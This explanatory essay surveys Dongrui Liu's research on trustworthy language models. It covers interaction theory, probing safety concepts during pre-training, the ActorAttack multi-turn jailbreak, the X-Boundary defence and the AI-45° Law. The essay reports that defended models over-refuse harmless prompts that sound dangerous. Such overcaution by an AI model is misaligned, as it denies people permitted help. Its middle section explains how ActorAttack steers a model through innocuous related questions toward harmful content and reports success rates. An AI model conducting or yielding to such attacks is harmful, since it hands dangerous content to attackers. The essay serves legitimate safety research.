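# Dongrui Liu's research on trustworthy language models and frontier AI risk

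## From explaining neural networks to tracing safety concepts in pre-training, up to 2024

Dongrui Liu is a research scientist at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Liu studies whether large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can be trusted to give true answers, protect private information, refuse requests for dangerous help, and operate a computer safely on their own. The early papers are about the theory of what neural networks learn. Later ones cover attacks on chatbots and a defence against those attacks, and include the laboratory's reports on the risks of the most capable models. Nearly all of the papers are collaborations, some with dozens of authors, and an author list rarely shows who did what.

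Liu took a first degree at Northeastern University and a doctorate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University under Quanshi Zhang, whose group seeks mathematical explanations of what happens inside neural networks. Several of Liu's papers from those years deal with three-dimensional sensor data, partly for self-driving cars, rather than language. Liu graduated in March 2024 and joined the laboratory in April, but had started working on language models shortly before the move. A February 2024 paper on them already lists Liu under both institutions.

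### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus of text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as polite answers or refusals of harmful requests. Most safety training happens during fine-tuning.

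A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's representation at that layer. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Many companies release only the finished model, but a few open projects publish the whole series of checkpoints, so outsiders can examine what the model had learned by a given point in training.

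### Measuring how complex a concept is

People who train neural networks have long suspected that networks learn simple patterns first. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (2021), a blog survey, reports that standard training is biased toward simple classifiers and that simple but still predictive features appear earliest. But "simple" can mean many things. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts* (NeurIPS 2023), Liu, Huiqi Deng and colleagues proposed a definition and tried to derive this order of learning from it. Liu and Deng share first authorship, and Zhang supervised.

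Take an input with n parts, say the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Cover some of them with a neutral filler and record the network's output, a single number such as its score for one answer. Write v(T) for the output when only the parts in the set T are visible. The interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The alternating signs take away whatever the smaller groups already account for. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend; in their version the parts are players and v is what a coalition of players can earn.

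A two-word case makes it concrete. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network's score for the meaning "beginner" is 0.1 with both words covered, 0.3 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible, and 2.0 with both. Then

I({green, hand}) = 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6.

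"Green" by itself gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and "hand" by itself gets 0.1. These two values, the 0.1 from the fully covered input, and the pair's 1.6 add up to the network's full score of 2.0, so most of the score comes from the pair.

The interactions add up to the right total for any function, so this is not evidence about networks. The empirical claim is that nearly all of the 2^n possible interactions are close to zero and a few account for the output. In the networks they trained, Li and Zhang counted roughly 20 to 80 interactions per input with more than 5% of the strength of the strongest one. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* proves that such sparsity follows if high-order derivatives of the output vanish, the network's confidence rises as less of the input is covered, and that confidence does not collapse when much of the input is covered.

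Liu and colleagues measure the complexity of an interaction by its order, which is the number of parts in it. For example, "green hand" has order 2. An interaction behaves like a logical AND because covering any one part removes the effect, so an interaction of order ten requires all ten parts to be present. They state clearly that this differs from complexity as people experience it. A person recognises a big ball as easily as a small one, but the big ball covers more pixels, so a network needs an interaction of higher order to recognise it.

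### Why high orders should be harder to learn

The argument goes through noise. Two photographs of the same kind of object differ by small deformations and rotations that nobody can write down neatly, so Liu and colleagues use a stand-in, random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each part of the input. They expand the interaction into a Taylor series, a sum of products of simple terms. The lowest term for a set S is a product of |S| factors, each equal to 1 plus a bit of noise, and its variance is

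(1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1,

where τ is how far a part has to move before it counts as covered. If σ is half of τ, the variance is 0.25 at order 1 and about 8.3 at order 10. It grows exponentially.

The paper then models the network as a linear regression whose inputs are the interactions, each either present or absent. The more an input varies between images of the same category, the harder it is to fit, and high-order interactions vary more than low-order ones.

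This argument has two weak points. The variance formula holds for single terms of the series, and extending it to the whole interaction is, in the paper's own word, "rough", because the weights on the terms follow no simple pattern. The theorem also concerns sensitivity to noise and does not cover the training procedure, so the connection to learning speed depends on the regression picture and on experiments.

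The team trained six image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-11 and a ResNet, each on two picture collections) and two small networks on tables of census and television-news data. They cut the pictures into patches because treating every pixel as a part would have required far too much computation. When they added slight noise to the inputs, the variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with order. In the main test, they compared the network's interactions after each pass through the training data with those of the finished network, and the low-order ones approached their final values sooner. In a further test, the low-order interactions also changed less under adversarial noise, which is designed to fool the network.

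The authors use this to reinterpret an older observation that networks learn normal pictures before they learn to assign random labels to white noise. Noise has no small recurring combinations of patches, so a network has to memorise each noisy picture as one large interaction. A follow-up, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), complicates the idea that networks learn low-order interactions first. According to this paper, a network starts with medium- and high-order interactions, loses them, and only then learns interactions of gradually increasing order.

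### Are these interactions concepts?

The sharpest early doubt came from Zhang's own group, when Li and Zhang raised the possibility that the interaction is "just a mathematical transformation", a way of splitting up a number that corresponds to nothing the network has learned. They reasoned that if interactions represent real concepts, a few should be enough to explain an output, the same ones should recur across inputs and across separately trained networks, and each should consistently push toward one category. Most of their networks passed these four tests. They also describe three extreme cases in which a network is unlikely to learn transferable concepts, and concede that they cannot prove that such concepts emerge in general.

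A year later, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that poor generalization still made it hard to regard such interactions as faithful basic patterns, and they built a method that keeps only the interactions shared by several networks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, including Liu, acknowledge in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* that no definition of a network's concepts is universally accepted. Liu and colleagues themselves do not guarantee that an interaction will clearly match a human concept.

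Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) provide both the best support and the most awkward objection from outside the group. In *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions among up to about a thousand input parts, they also report that language-model outputs depend on few combinations, most of which involve fewer than five parts. But they replaced the Harsanyi formula with a Fourier transform because the formula amplifies noise in practice. One interaction of order 10 adds and subtracts 1,024 separate outputs, and the noise in each output enters the total. If the noise were independent across outputs, the variance of the total would double with each extra part.

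That is an exponential rise with order, which is what Liu and colleagues found. Their noise is shared between the covered versions of an input, so the errors are not really independent and the objection doesn't refute the result. Still, some of the instability they measured may come from the formula rather than the network. The same concern applies to the timing test, since a noisy quantity will appear to settle late. Two later papers that use these interactions, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which applies them to fine-tuned language models, include a step to remove small noise from the outputs because high orders are so sensitive to it.

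When part of an input is covered, such as a word replaced with filler, the result may be unlike anything in the training data. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) describes this risk for fixed fillers. Drawing replacement values from other examples doesn't fully solve the problem. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that when the parts of an input depend on each other, this can produce combinations of values that never occur, and the network then has to extrapolate. The finding that a few small combinations of input parts account for much of a network's output still looks fairly solid, because an independent group also found it using different mathematics. It is less certain how much harder the large combinations are to learn.

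### Safety concepts during pre-training

Liu's first work on the trustworthiness of language models also examined what a network learns and when, but with entirely different tools. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated when in pre-training a model begins to distinguish true statements from false ones, or toxic statements from harmless ones. Liu is the fourth of eight authors. The first three share equal credit, and the corresponding authors are Yong Liu and Jing Shao.

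The team picked five dimensions of trustworthiness and, for each, assembled a set of sentences that each had one of two labels. For reliability, they used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and paired each question with a correct or incorrect answer. For toxicity, they used ToxiGen, which contains toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. For privacy, they used part of the ConfAIde benchmark. This was too small, so they had GPT-4 write more examples and kept those that it judged the same way five times. For fairness, they used stereotyped and other sentences from StereoSet. For robustness, they took sentences from film reviews and randomly changed the case of some letters (5% according to the main text, 20% according to the appendix).

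The robustness set is an odd fit because it tests whether the model's activations differ between a clean sentence and one with unusual capitalization. A model could distinguish the two perfectly and still make mistakes on the second.

The model was Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers from the open project LLM360, which published 360 checkpoints. At every checkpoint and every layer, the researchers fed in the sentences, took the representation of the last token, and trained a linear probe on it, a simple classifier that draws one flat boundary between two classes. They trained 360 × 32 = 11,520 probes for each dimension. The classes were about equal in size, so guessing would score around 50%.

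Accuracy rose early in pre-training and fluctuated after that. It was highest in the middle layers, around the 12th and 18th. A shorter experiment on OLMo, another open 7-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern. So the model linearly encodes the information needed to separate the classes long before anyone fine-tunes it for safety.

### Steering with an old checkpoint

The next step was to do something with that separation. The researchers averaged the representations of the positive examples at a given layer, did the same for the negative examples, and subtracted:

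v = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

The result is a steering vector, a direction that leads from "false" toward "true" or from "toxic" toward "benign". While the model writes, one adds it to the representation h at that layer, at every step:

h′ = h + α·v,

where α sets the strength. No parameter changes. (X-Boundary, a defence that Liu worked on later, also acts on representations, but through training.) The unusual part is where the vector came from. Qian and colleagues took it from checkpoint 179, halfway through pre-training, and applied it to AmberChat, the fine-tuned chat model that descends from Amber. For comparison they also made a vector from AmberChat itself.

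With both vectors built from TruthfulQA, the scores were as follows. Higher is better except for toxic output.

| Test | AmberChat alone | Vector from halfway checkpoint | Vector from AmberChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful × informative (TruthfulQA) | 0.373 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Share of toxic output (ToxiGen) | 0.092 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Privacy (ConfAIde) | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.519 |
| Fairness (StereoSet) | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
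| Robustness (altered film reviews) | 0.576 | 0.523 | 0.537 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.339 |

The gain in truthfulness is large. The share of informative answers hardly changed (0.948 to 0.934), so the gain did not come from the model answering "no comment" more often. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions did much worse. Training all the parameters brought the combined score only to 0.406 and cut the general knowledge score to 0.236. On OLMo, a vector from a pre-training checkpoint raised the combined score from 0.458 to 0.646.

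The old checkpoint's vector beat AmberChat's own by 0.022, but that lead could easily be luck. The team held out half of the 817 questions for testing, so the gap amounts to about nine questions. The two vectors perform about equally well, which suggests that the direction for "true" stays in much the same place from the middle of pre-training through fine-tuning.

The lower rows show trade-offs in both directions. When the researchers built the halfway vector from StereoSet instead, fairness rose from 0.538 to 0.580 but the truthfulness score dropped from 0.373 to 0.285. Increasing the strength, α, kept reducing toxic output, but past a certain point the model began to repeat itself and then produced gibberish. A vector built from 10,000 examples of general safety data improved several dimensions at once, though AmberSafe, a version of the model with full safety training, still performed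 best overall.

### What a probe can show

A probe can show that information is present in a model's representations, but not that the model uses it when it answers. In this paper, AmberChat's own answers on fairness, privacy and robustness are right 51% to 58% of the time on two-way choices, where guessing would get 50%, although probes on the model it was built from separate the same concepts well. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues had made the general point in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), where probes recovered properties of sentences that a model didn't need for its task. The probes may also rely on surface clues, since toxic sentences use different words from benign ones. A classifier trained only on word counts would have been a useful comparison.

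Qian and colleagues acknowledged the gap and tried to close it. They took the difference between the predictions of AmberChat and those of the last pre-training checkpoint, and added it to the predictions of earlier checkpoints. This made the earlier checkpoints better at picking true answers, and some did better than AmberChat. The result is consistent with the idea that these checkpoints already had knowledge they weren't using, although the correction comes from a finished chat model and may have added knowledge they lacked.

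Steering is stronger evidence than probing because it is an intervention. Changing the direction changes the answers, which shows that the direction can influence the output but not how much the unsteered model relies on it. The team also found that checkpoints with higher probe accuracy gave better steering vectors, but both improve as pre-training goes on, so the correlation may mostly reflect the amount of training.

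### Fitting, then compression

The last experiment uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells about another (and one that Qian and Liu later tracked through a model's written reasoning). For quantities X and Y with joint probability density p(x, y), it is

I(X; Y) = ∬ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy.

Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. Here X is the representation at the first layer, which stands for the input, T is the representation at a later layer, and Y is the label, such as true or false. Early on, both I(T; X) and I(T; Y) rose. Then, over a much longer phase, I(T; X) fell while I(T; Y) kept rising. The authors call the first phase "fitting", in which the model takes in everything, and the second "compression", in which it discards detail and keeps what is relevant to the label. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby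 had described the same pattern in small networks in 2017.

I(T; X) only fell across the published checkpoints, so the first phase was missing. Because this contradicted the 2017 pattern, the researchers re-ran the earliest part of pre-training, saved checkpoints more often, and found the rise there. Trying this was sensible, and they report it openly, but they were looking for a pattern they already expected.

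Researchers disputed compression well before this paper. Andrew Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2019), found that whether it appeared depended on the type of artificial neuron, and that networks could generalize well without it. Bernhard Geiger's 2021 review of such studies concluded that the compression they plot is often geometric, with representations bunching together, and not necessarily a loss of information. The same concern applies to Qian and colleagues' results. Because mutual information is very hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, they instead used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that they computed from distances between representations. Doubling all the representations loses no information, yet it can change this measure. The two phases are probably a real change in how the representations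 are laid out, but the measurement doesn't establish that the second phase is forgetting.

Qian and colleagues observed pre-training without altering it, but later groups have begun to alter the data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on mixtures with more or less toxic text. More toxic text gave a cleaner linear representation of toxicity, which made it easier to steer the models away from toxic output afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered hazardous biology out of the corpus, and the resulting models resisted long attempts to train the knowledge back in. Cameron Tice and colleagues reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems made models choose harmful actions less often. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* bears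 most directly on the 2024 paper, because it ties the clarity of a concept's representation to the training data. It is also in some tension with *Deep Ignorance*, because a steering vector for a concept requires a model that has learned the concept.

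## Multi-turn jailbreaks and the X-Boundary defence, 2024 to 2025

A language model retains what it learned about explosives or fraud in pre-training even after its developers train it to refuse questions on those subjects. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the request over several messages and obtains content that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. Liu worked first on an attack of this kind and then on a defence.

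*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented the attack. Qibing Ren, Hao Li and Liu share first authorship. They first released the paper in October 2024 as "Derail Yourself" and called the attack ActorAttack, which they renamed ActorBreaker in the revised paper. The revised paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing.

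### What safety training leaves out

ActorAttack leads a model from harmless questions about people and things connected with a dangerous subject towards the dangerous content itself.

Ren and colleagues argue that this works because safety training covers a narrower range of text than pre-training. Pre-training text covers dangerous subjects in many settings, most of them innocent. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mainly single questions with single answers. The model learns to refuse text that resembles those examples, but a question that is related in meaning and innocently worded falls outside their range. Ren and colleagues call this a natural distribution shift. The messages are in ordinary English, whereas some earlier jailbreaks relied on ciphers or strings of odd characters.

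They tested the attack with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, on six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack obtains harmful content, averaged 77.7%, compared with 49.3% for Crescendo, the best earlier multi-turn method in the comparison. Even against o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, the attack succeeded on 60% of requests.

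Two further results fit the explanation. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated the messages in these conversations much less dangerous than the original requests. Against five of the models, the attack worked 72.7% of the time when the messages were fixed in advance and 81.2% of the time when the attacker could adapt them to the replies. The authors attribute this to the models having read similar web text, though similar safety training would explain it just as well.

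The 77.7% depends on several attempts per request. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Xiaodong Liu and colleagues (2026) reran ActorAttack on their own list of harmful requests, with one attempt per request and a different judge. ActorAttack succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-4.1-mini and 41% on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Widening the training data

To widen safety training, Ren and colleagues used their own attack to produce conversations from 600 harmful requests, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench. They put a refusal at the point in each conversation where the model first gave harmful content. This produced 1,680 safety dialogues, which they mixed with twice as much ordinary conversation and used to train Llama-3-8B.

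They trained it in two ways. One was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the refusals. The other was circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. Circuit breaking changes the model's representations of harmful text so that they no longer resemble the originals, but preserves its representations of harmless text. The model then becomes incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful.

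| Defence on Llama-3-8B | Success of ActorAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogues | 32% |
| Circuit breaking, single-turn data only | 28% |
| Circuit breaking with the dialogues | 16.5% |

The dialogues helped, but circuit breaking without any of them did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning with all of them. So the training method matters about as much as the range of the training data. More dialogues of the same kind added little after the first 500, which had already brought the rate down to 34%.

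Ordinary fine-tuning made the model less helpful. Its school mathematics score fell from 77.9% to 73.3% and its programming score fell from 58.5% to 52.4%, although its general knowledge score held steady. Ren and colleagues list this trade-off as a limitation.

### Why defended models refuse too much

Defences can also cause over-refusal, which tests of mathematics and programming don't measure. A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as "What are the harmful effects of meth on the human body?" In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal for four existing defences and proposed a fifth that causes less. Xiaoya Lu and Liu share first authorship. The paper appeared in February 2025, and a revised version was published that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

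Besides ordinary fine-tuning and circuit breaking, they tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and gradient ascent, which makes it less likely to predict harmful text. All four methods made multi-turn attacks less successful but also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

Lu and colleagues trace this to the models' representations. They call a request "boundary-safe" if it is harmless but mentions something sensitive, like the question about meth. The model represents such requests similarly to harmful ones. If a defence is trained to move harmful representations without separating them from boundary-safe ones, it moves both, and the model refuses both kinds of request. The probes from the pre-training study had separated toxic statements from benign ones fairly well, but a probe that classifies most text correctly can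 still misclassify text close to the boundary.

As evidence, the authors used t-SNE to plot representations from the tenth layer of Llama-3-8B in two dimensions. After training with each of the four defences, some boundary-safe points lay among the harmful ones. t-SNE distorts distances, so the overlap is only suggestive. They also measured angles between the average representations, which is better evidence, and found that their own method widened the angle between boundary-safe answers and refusals.

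### The three losses

X-Boundary keeps the two parts of circuit breaking and adds a third. Each part is a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Write R(x) for the representation of a text x in the model during training, and R₀(x) for its representation in a frozen copy of the original model. Each text is a question with an answer. Let h be a harmful question with a harmful answer, r a harmful question with a refusal, and b a boundary-safe question with a helpful answer. The losses are

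erase: L_e = average of max(0, cos(R(h), R₀(h)))

retain: L_r = average of ‖R(x) − R₀(x)‖

separate: L_s = average of max(0, cos(R(r), R₀(b))).

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Before training, R(h) and R₀(h) are identical, so the erase loss starts at 1. It reaches 0 when the representation of the harmful text is at right angles to the original.

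The retain loss is the average distance that the representations of ordinary conversations, boundary-safe answers and refusals have moved. According to the paper, the erase and retain losses together move most harmful representations towards those of refusals, because the harmful ones have to move and the refusals stay roughly where they were.

This is why the separate loss acts on refusals rather than harmful answers. If harmful text is going to end up among the refusals, the refusals need to be far from the boundary-safe answers.

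Suppose that a representation had only two numbers, with a boundary-safe answer at (4, 3) and a refusal at (3, 4). Both have length 5, so the cosine is

(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96,

and the separate loss is 0.96. If training moves the refusal to (−3, 4), the cosine becomes (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 and the loss disappears. Pushing the refusal further gains nothing, because the formula counts negative cosines as zero. But the retain loss also covers refusals, and this one has moved a distance of 6. The two losses pull against each other, so in practice training has to settle on a compromise.

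The total loss is a weighted sum,

L = c_r·L_r + c_e·L_e + c_s·L_s,

and the weights change during training. At step t, c_e and c_s both equal α(1 − t/β), while c_r equals αt/β. For Llama-3-8B, the authors set α to 10 and β to 300 and trained for 180 steps. The erase and separate losses therefore start with a weight of 10 and end with 4, while the retain loss goes from 0 to 6. Early steps mostly break things, and later steps put more and more effort into protecting what should survive. All this ran on a single graphics processor.

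### The comparison on Llama-3-8B

Lu and colleagues attacked each version of the model with the multi-turn methods ActorAttack, RedQueen and Crescendo. They measured over-refusal with four sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest), and the over-refusal column gives the average. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Over-refusal | School mathematics | Programming |
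|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 9.4 | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 37.2 | 76.2 | 54.3 |
| Preference optimization | 17.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 26.7 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.5 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 77.9 | 62.2 |
| Circuit breaking | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 34.8 | 78.5 | 59.8 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 78.7 | 59.8 |

Circuit breaking and X-Boundary stop these attacks about equally well. Out of 1,000 harmless prompts like those in the tests, the untouched model would refuse about 94, the circuit-broken model 348 and the X-Boundary model 148. The rates in everyday use would be lower, since most questions don't sound dangerous. X-Boundary still makes the model refuse more harmless prompts, and the increase is largest on PHTest, where refusals rise from 13.7% to 28.7%.

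ActorAttack succeeds against the undefended model 58.5% of the time here, compared with 78% in the earlier paper. Lu and colleagues used a fixed set of messages, so the attacker could not adapt to the replies, and they judged the answers with HarmBench's own classifier instead of GPT-4o. Ren and colleagues had found that fixing the messages lowered the success rate on this model from 79% to 68%, which accounts for about half of the gap. The change of judge probably explains much of the rest. Both papers report 16.5% for circuit breaking with multi-turn data, but because the tests differ, the second figure doesn't confirm the first.

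### Where the improvement comes from

X-Boundary differs from circuit breaking in using the separate loss and in training on up to 500 boundary-safe prompts from OR-Bench with helpful answers from GPT-4o. The authors added the components one at a time, so their results show how much each contributed.

| Llama-3-8B, trained with | ActorAttack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking, single-turn data | 36.5% | 17.1% |
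| + multi-turn data | 16.5% | 34.8% |
| + boundary-safe examples | 15.0% | 19.8% |
| + separate loss (X-Boundary) | 16.5% | 14.8% |

The multi-turn data doubled over-refusal. Adding boundary-safe examples, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, then reduced it by 15 points, and the separate loss reduced it by another 5. The separate loss accounted for roughly 40% of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B and 30% on Mistral-7B, the other two models in this test. It helps, but most of the gain over circuit breaking comes from the boundary-safe examples.

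Lu and colleagues reply that adding examples is not enough on its own, because large numbers of them weaken the defence. This effect does not appear for ActorAttack on Llama-3-8B, but it does for RedQueen on Mistral-7B, where the examples raised the attack's success rate from 11.5% to 30% and the separate loss brought it back down to 13.5%.

X-Boundary's boundary-safe training prompts come from the same source as OR-Bench, so its 8% refusal rate on that test understates how often it refuses harmless prompts, even with overlapping prompts removed. XSTest and OKTest are better guides because people wrote their questions by hand. X-Boundary refuses 8.4% of XSTest questions and 14% of OKTest questions, compared with 23.6% and 27.7% for circuit breaking.

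The same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports Ren and colleagues' view that safety training is too narrow. Circuit breaking with single-turn data reduced ActorAttack's success rate only from 76% to 63%, while adding the multi-turn data reduced it to 15.5%. Wider data mattered much more for this model than for Llama.

The paper also argues that a clearer boundary speeds up training. The training loss reached a chosen threshold 26% sooner on Llama-3-8B and 18% sooner on Qwen2.5-7B, with a different threshold for each model. The supporting proof in the February 2025 version contains an error. For representations that fit inside n balls of radius Δ, it bounds a measure of their spread, for samples of m points, by 24√(n/m) when m ≤ n/(2Δ)². It then concludes that this bound is smaller than 48Δ, but the condition makes √(n/m) at least 2Δ, so the bound is at least 48Δ. The claim about speed therefore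 depends on the training curves of the two models.

### Larger models, reasoning models and new attacks

The largest model in the paper, Qwen2.5-14B, is small compared with commercial chatbots. On this model, X-Boundary reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 71.5% to 25%, about as much as circuit breaking did. X-Boundary's over-refusal rate averaged 8%, compared with 48% for circuit breaking.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer were harder to protect. On one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, ActorAttack succeeded 83.5% of the time with no defence, 77.5% with circuit breaking and 34% with X-Boundary. When X-Boundary takes effect, the model's reasoning turns into gibberish, so the authors wrote rules to detect this, stop the model and substitute a refusal. They see X-Boundary as an addition to other safety training,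 including reinforcement learning.

All the attacks were already known, and one of them, ActorAttack, was used to generate the defence's multi-turn training data. RedQueen and Crescendo were not, so the results against them are better evidence that the protection generalizes. But the Crescendo rates differ by multiples of two percentage points, which is consistent with a test of only 50 requests. The evaluation also included no attack designed specifically to defeat X-Boundary.

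Other groups have since tested the defence. *NEXUS* (2025), which introduces a newer multi-turn attack, also reports that Crescendo succeeds against Llama-3-8B 60% of the time with no defence, 47.5% with circuit breaking and 37% with X-Boundary. This is far less protection than Lu and colleagues found, though X-Boundary still does better than circuit breaking. Lu and colleagues generated their Crescendo messages with GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model in 2025, and a weak attacker may have made both defences look stronger than they are. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) also describes Crescendo as highly effective even against circuit breaking.

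More recent results are closer to the original ones. *D-Judge* (2026) reports that circuit breaking lowered the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17%. Adding a second defence, which rewords the model's replies to disrupt the attacker's automatic scoring, lowered the average to 3%. Song and colleagues built a collection of 10,389 multi-turn attacks and found that X-Boundary reduced their success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. X-Boundary worked best on hacking, fraud and weapons, and worst on advice in regulated fields, sexual content and harmful speech. Song and colleagues had selected attacks that worked on undefended models, including a Llama model, so some might have failed after almost any change to the model.

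It is less clear whether X-Boundary's low over-refusal carries over to other models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences and found that over-refusal depended strongly on both the defence and the model. X-Boundary's own average over-refusal rates range from 6% on two small reasoning models to 20% on Mistral-7B.

### How much depends on the judge

All of these success rates come from automated judges, which can give different results for the same attacks. Ren and colleagues checked theirs against the majority vote of ten human raters for each request. On Llama-3-8B, the human raters classified 80% of attacks as successful, compared with 74% for GPT-4o, 58% for Llama Guard 2 and 100% for OpenAI's moderation tool.

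The two judges disagree much more about attacks on a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5. X-Boundary requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models like GPT-5, but Song and colleagues tested how well GPT-5 resists multi-turn attacks without it. They used 880 new conversations written by a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard classified 32.4% of them as successful, and GPT-4o-mini classified 54.9% as successful. For CoSafe, an older collection of attacks, the figures were 0.6% and 51.9%. Both judges ranked the new conversations as the most effective against GPT-5.

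## The AI-45° Law and the SafeWork-R1 model, 2024 to 2025

With X-Boundary, Lu and colleagues aimed to make a model safer while keeping its mathematics and programming about as good as before. Shanghai AI Laboratory also aims, more ambitiously, to make models safer and more capable in the same training. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) stated this aim as a principle in December 2024, and in July 2025 the laboratory presented a model, SafeWork-R1, as a demonstration. Liu was not among the paper's four authors but had a senior role in SafeWork-R1.

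### The principle

Yang and colleagues hold that an AI system's safety should ideally improve at the same rate as its capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, such progress follows a 45-degree line, though they allow some deviation. In their view, actual development runs well below this line and produces "crippled AI", systems that are powerful but fragile. Further below are what they call red lines, for catastrophic risks, with yellow lines as early warnings.

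The AI-45° Law paper doesn't discuss what is wrong with rising above the line. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *R²AI*, a later position paper from the laboratory, that doing so may hold back innovation unnecessarily. They consider brief dips below the line tolerable, but think lasting ones risk catastrophe.

Yang and colleagues argue that developers should build safety into a model from the start instead of patching each weakness as it turns up. They propose three layers of methods, modelled on Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The bottom layer fits a model to human values through examples, as fine-tuning does. The middle layer lets people inspect a model's reasoning and change it while the model runs. They cite the 2024 study of pre-training checkpoints here. In the top layer, models examine their own decisions and work out what would have happened had they chosen differently.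 They left empirical validation of the framework to future work.

### Is it a law?

The 45° angle depends on the units, so it can't be a measurement. If a model's capability score rises from 60 to 70 and its safety score from 60 to 65, its path on a plot of safety against capability climbs at about 27 degrees when the axes have equal scales, but at 45 degrees if safety is counted in half-points. Yang and colleagues give no units for either axis, and test scores don't supply them, since a harder safety test would flatten the path. Sun and colleagues plot the scores of leading models and find capability ahead of safety at all the major laboratories, but exams and safety tests measure different things, so 80% on one can't be compared directly with 60% on the other.

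Yang and colleagues' best reply is that they call the law a "guiding principle" and say that strict adherence isn't mandatory. On that reading, the law is a rule about priorities, which the line illustrates. Sun and colleagues turn the rule into a procedure. Developers start with a system that is verifiably within a safety margin, accept an upgrade only if the new system is also within it, and repeat. If a system crosses the margin, they stop and rebuild from a verified checkpoint.

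This version could be tested if someone defined the margin. It also doesn't need safety and capability to improve at equal rates, a requirement that seems to come only from the image of a 45° line. A model that can barely help with a dangerous experiment may need far more protection than a slightly weaker one that can't.

### What the verifiers reward

Shanghai AI Laboratory's report *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. The authorship statement lists Liu as one of nine "core leads", below a scientific director, a technical lead and two co-leads. It defines a core lead as someone responsible for a major workstream, but gives the names alphabetically without matching them to workstreams.

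Most of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Simple rules can score a mathematics answer. For other material, the team trained three models, called verifiers, to do the scoring:

- The safety verifier judges whether an answer is safe. The people who labelled its training data also marked unnecessary refusals, so that it would not simply favour refusing.
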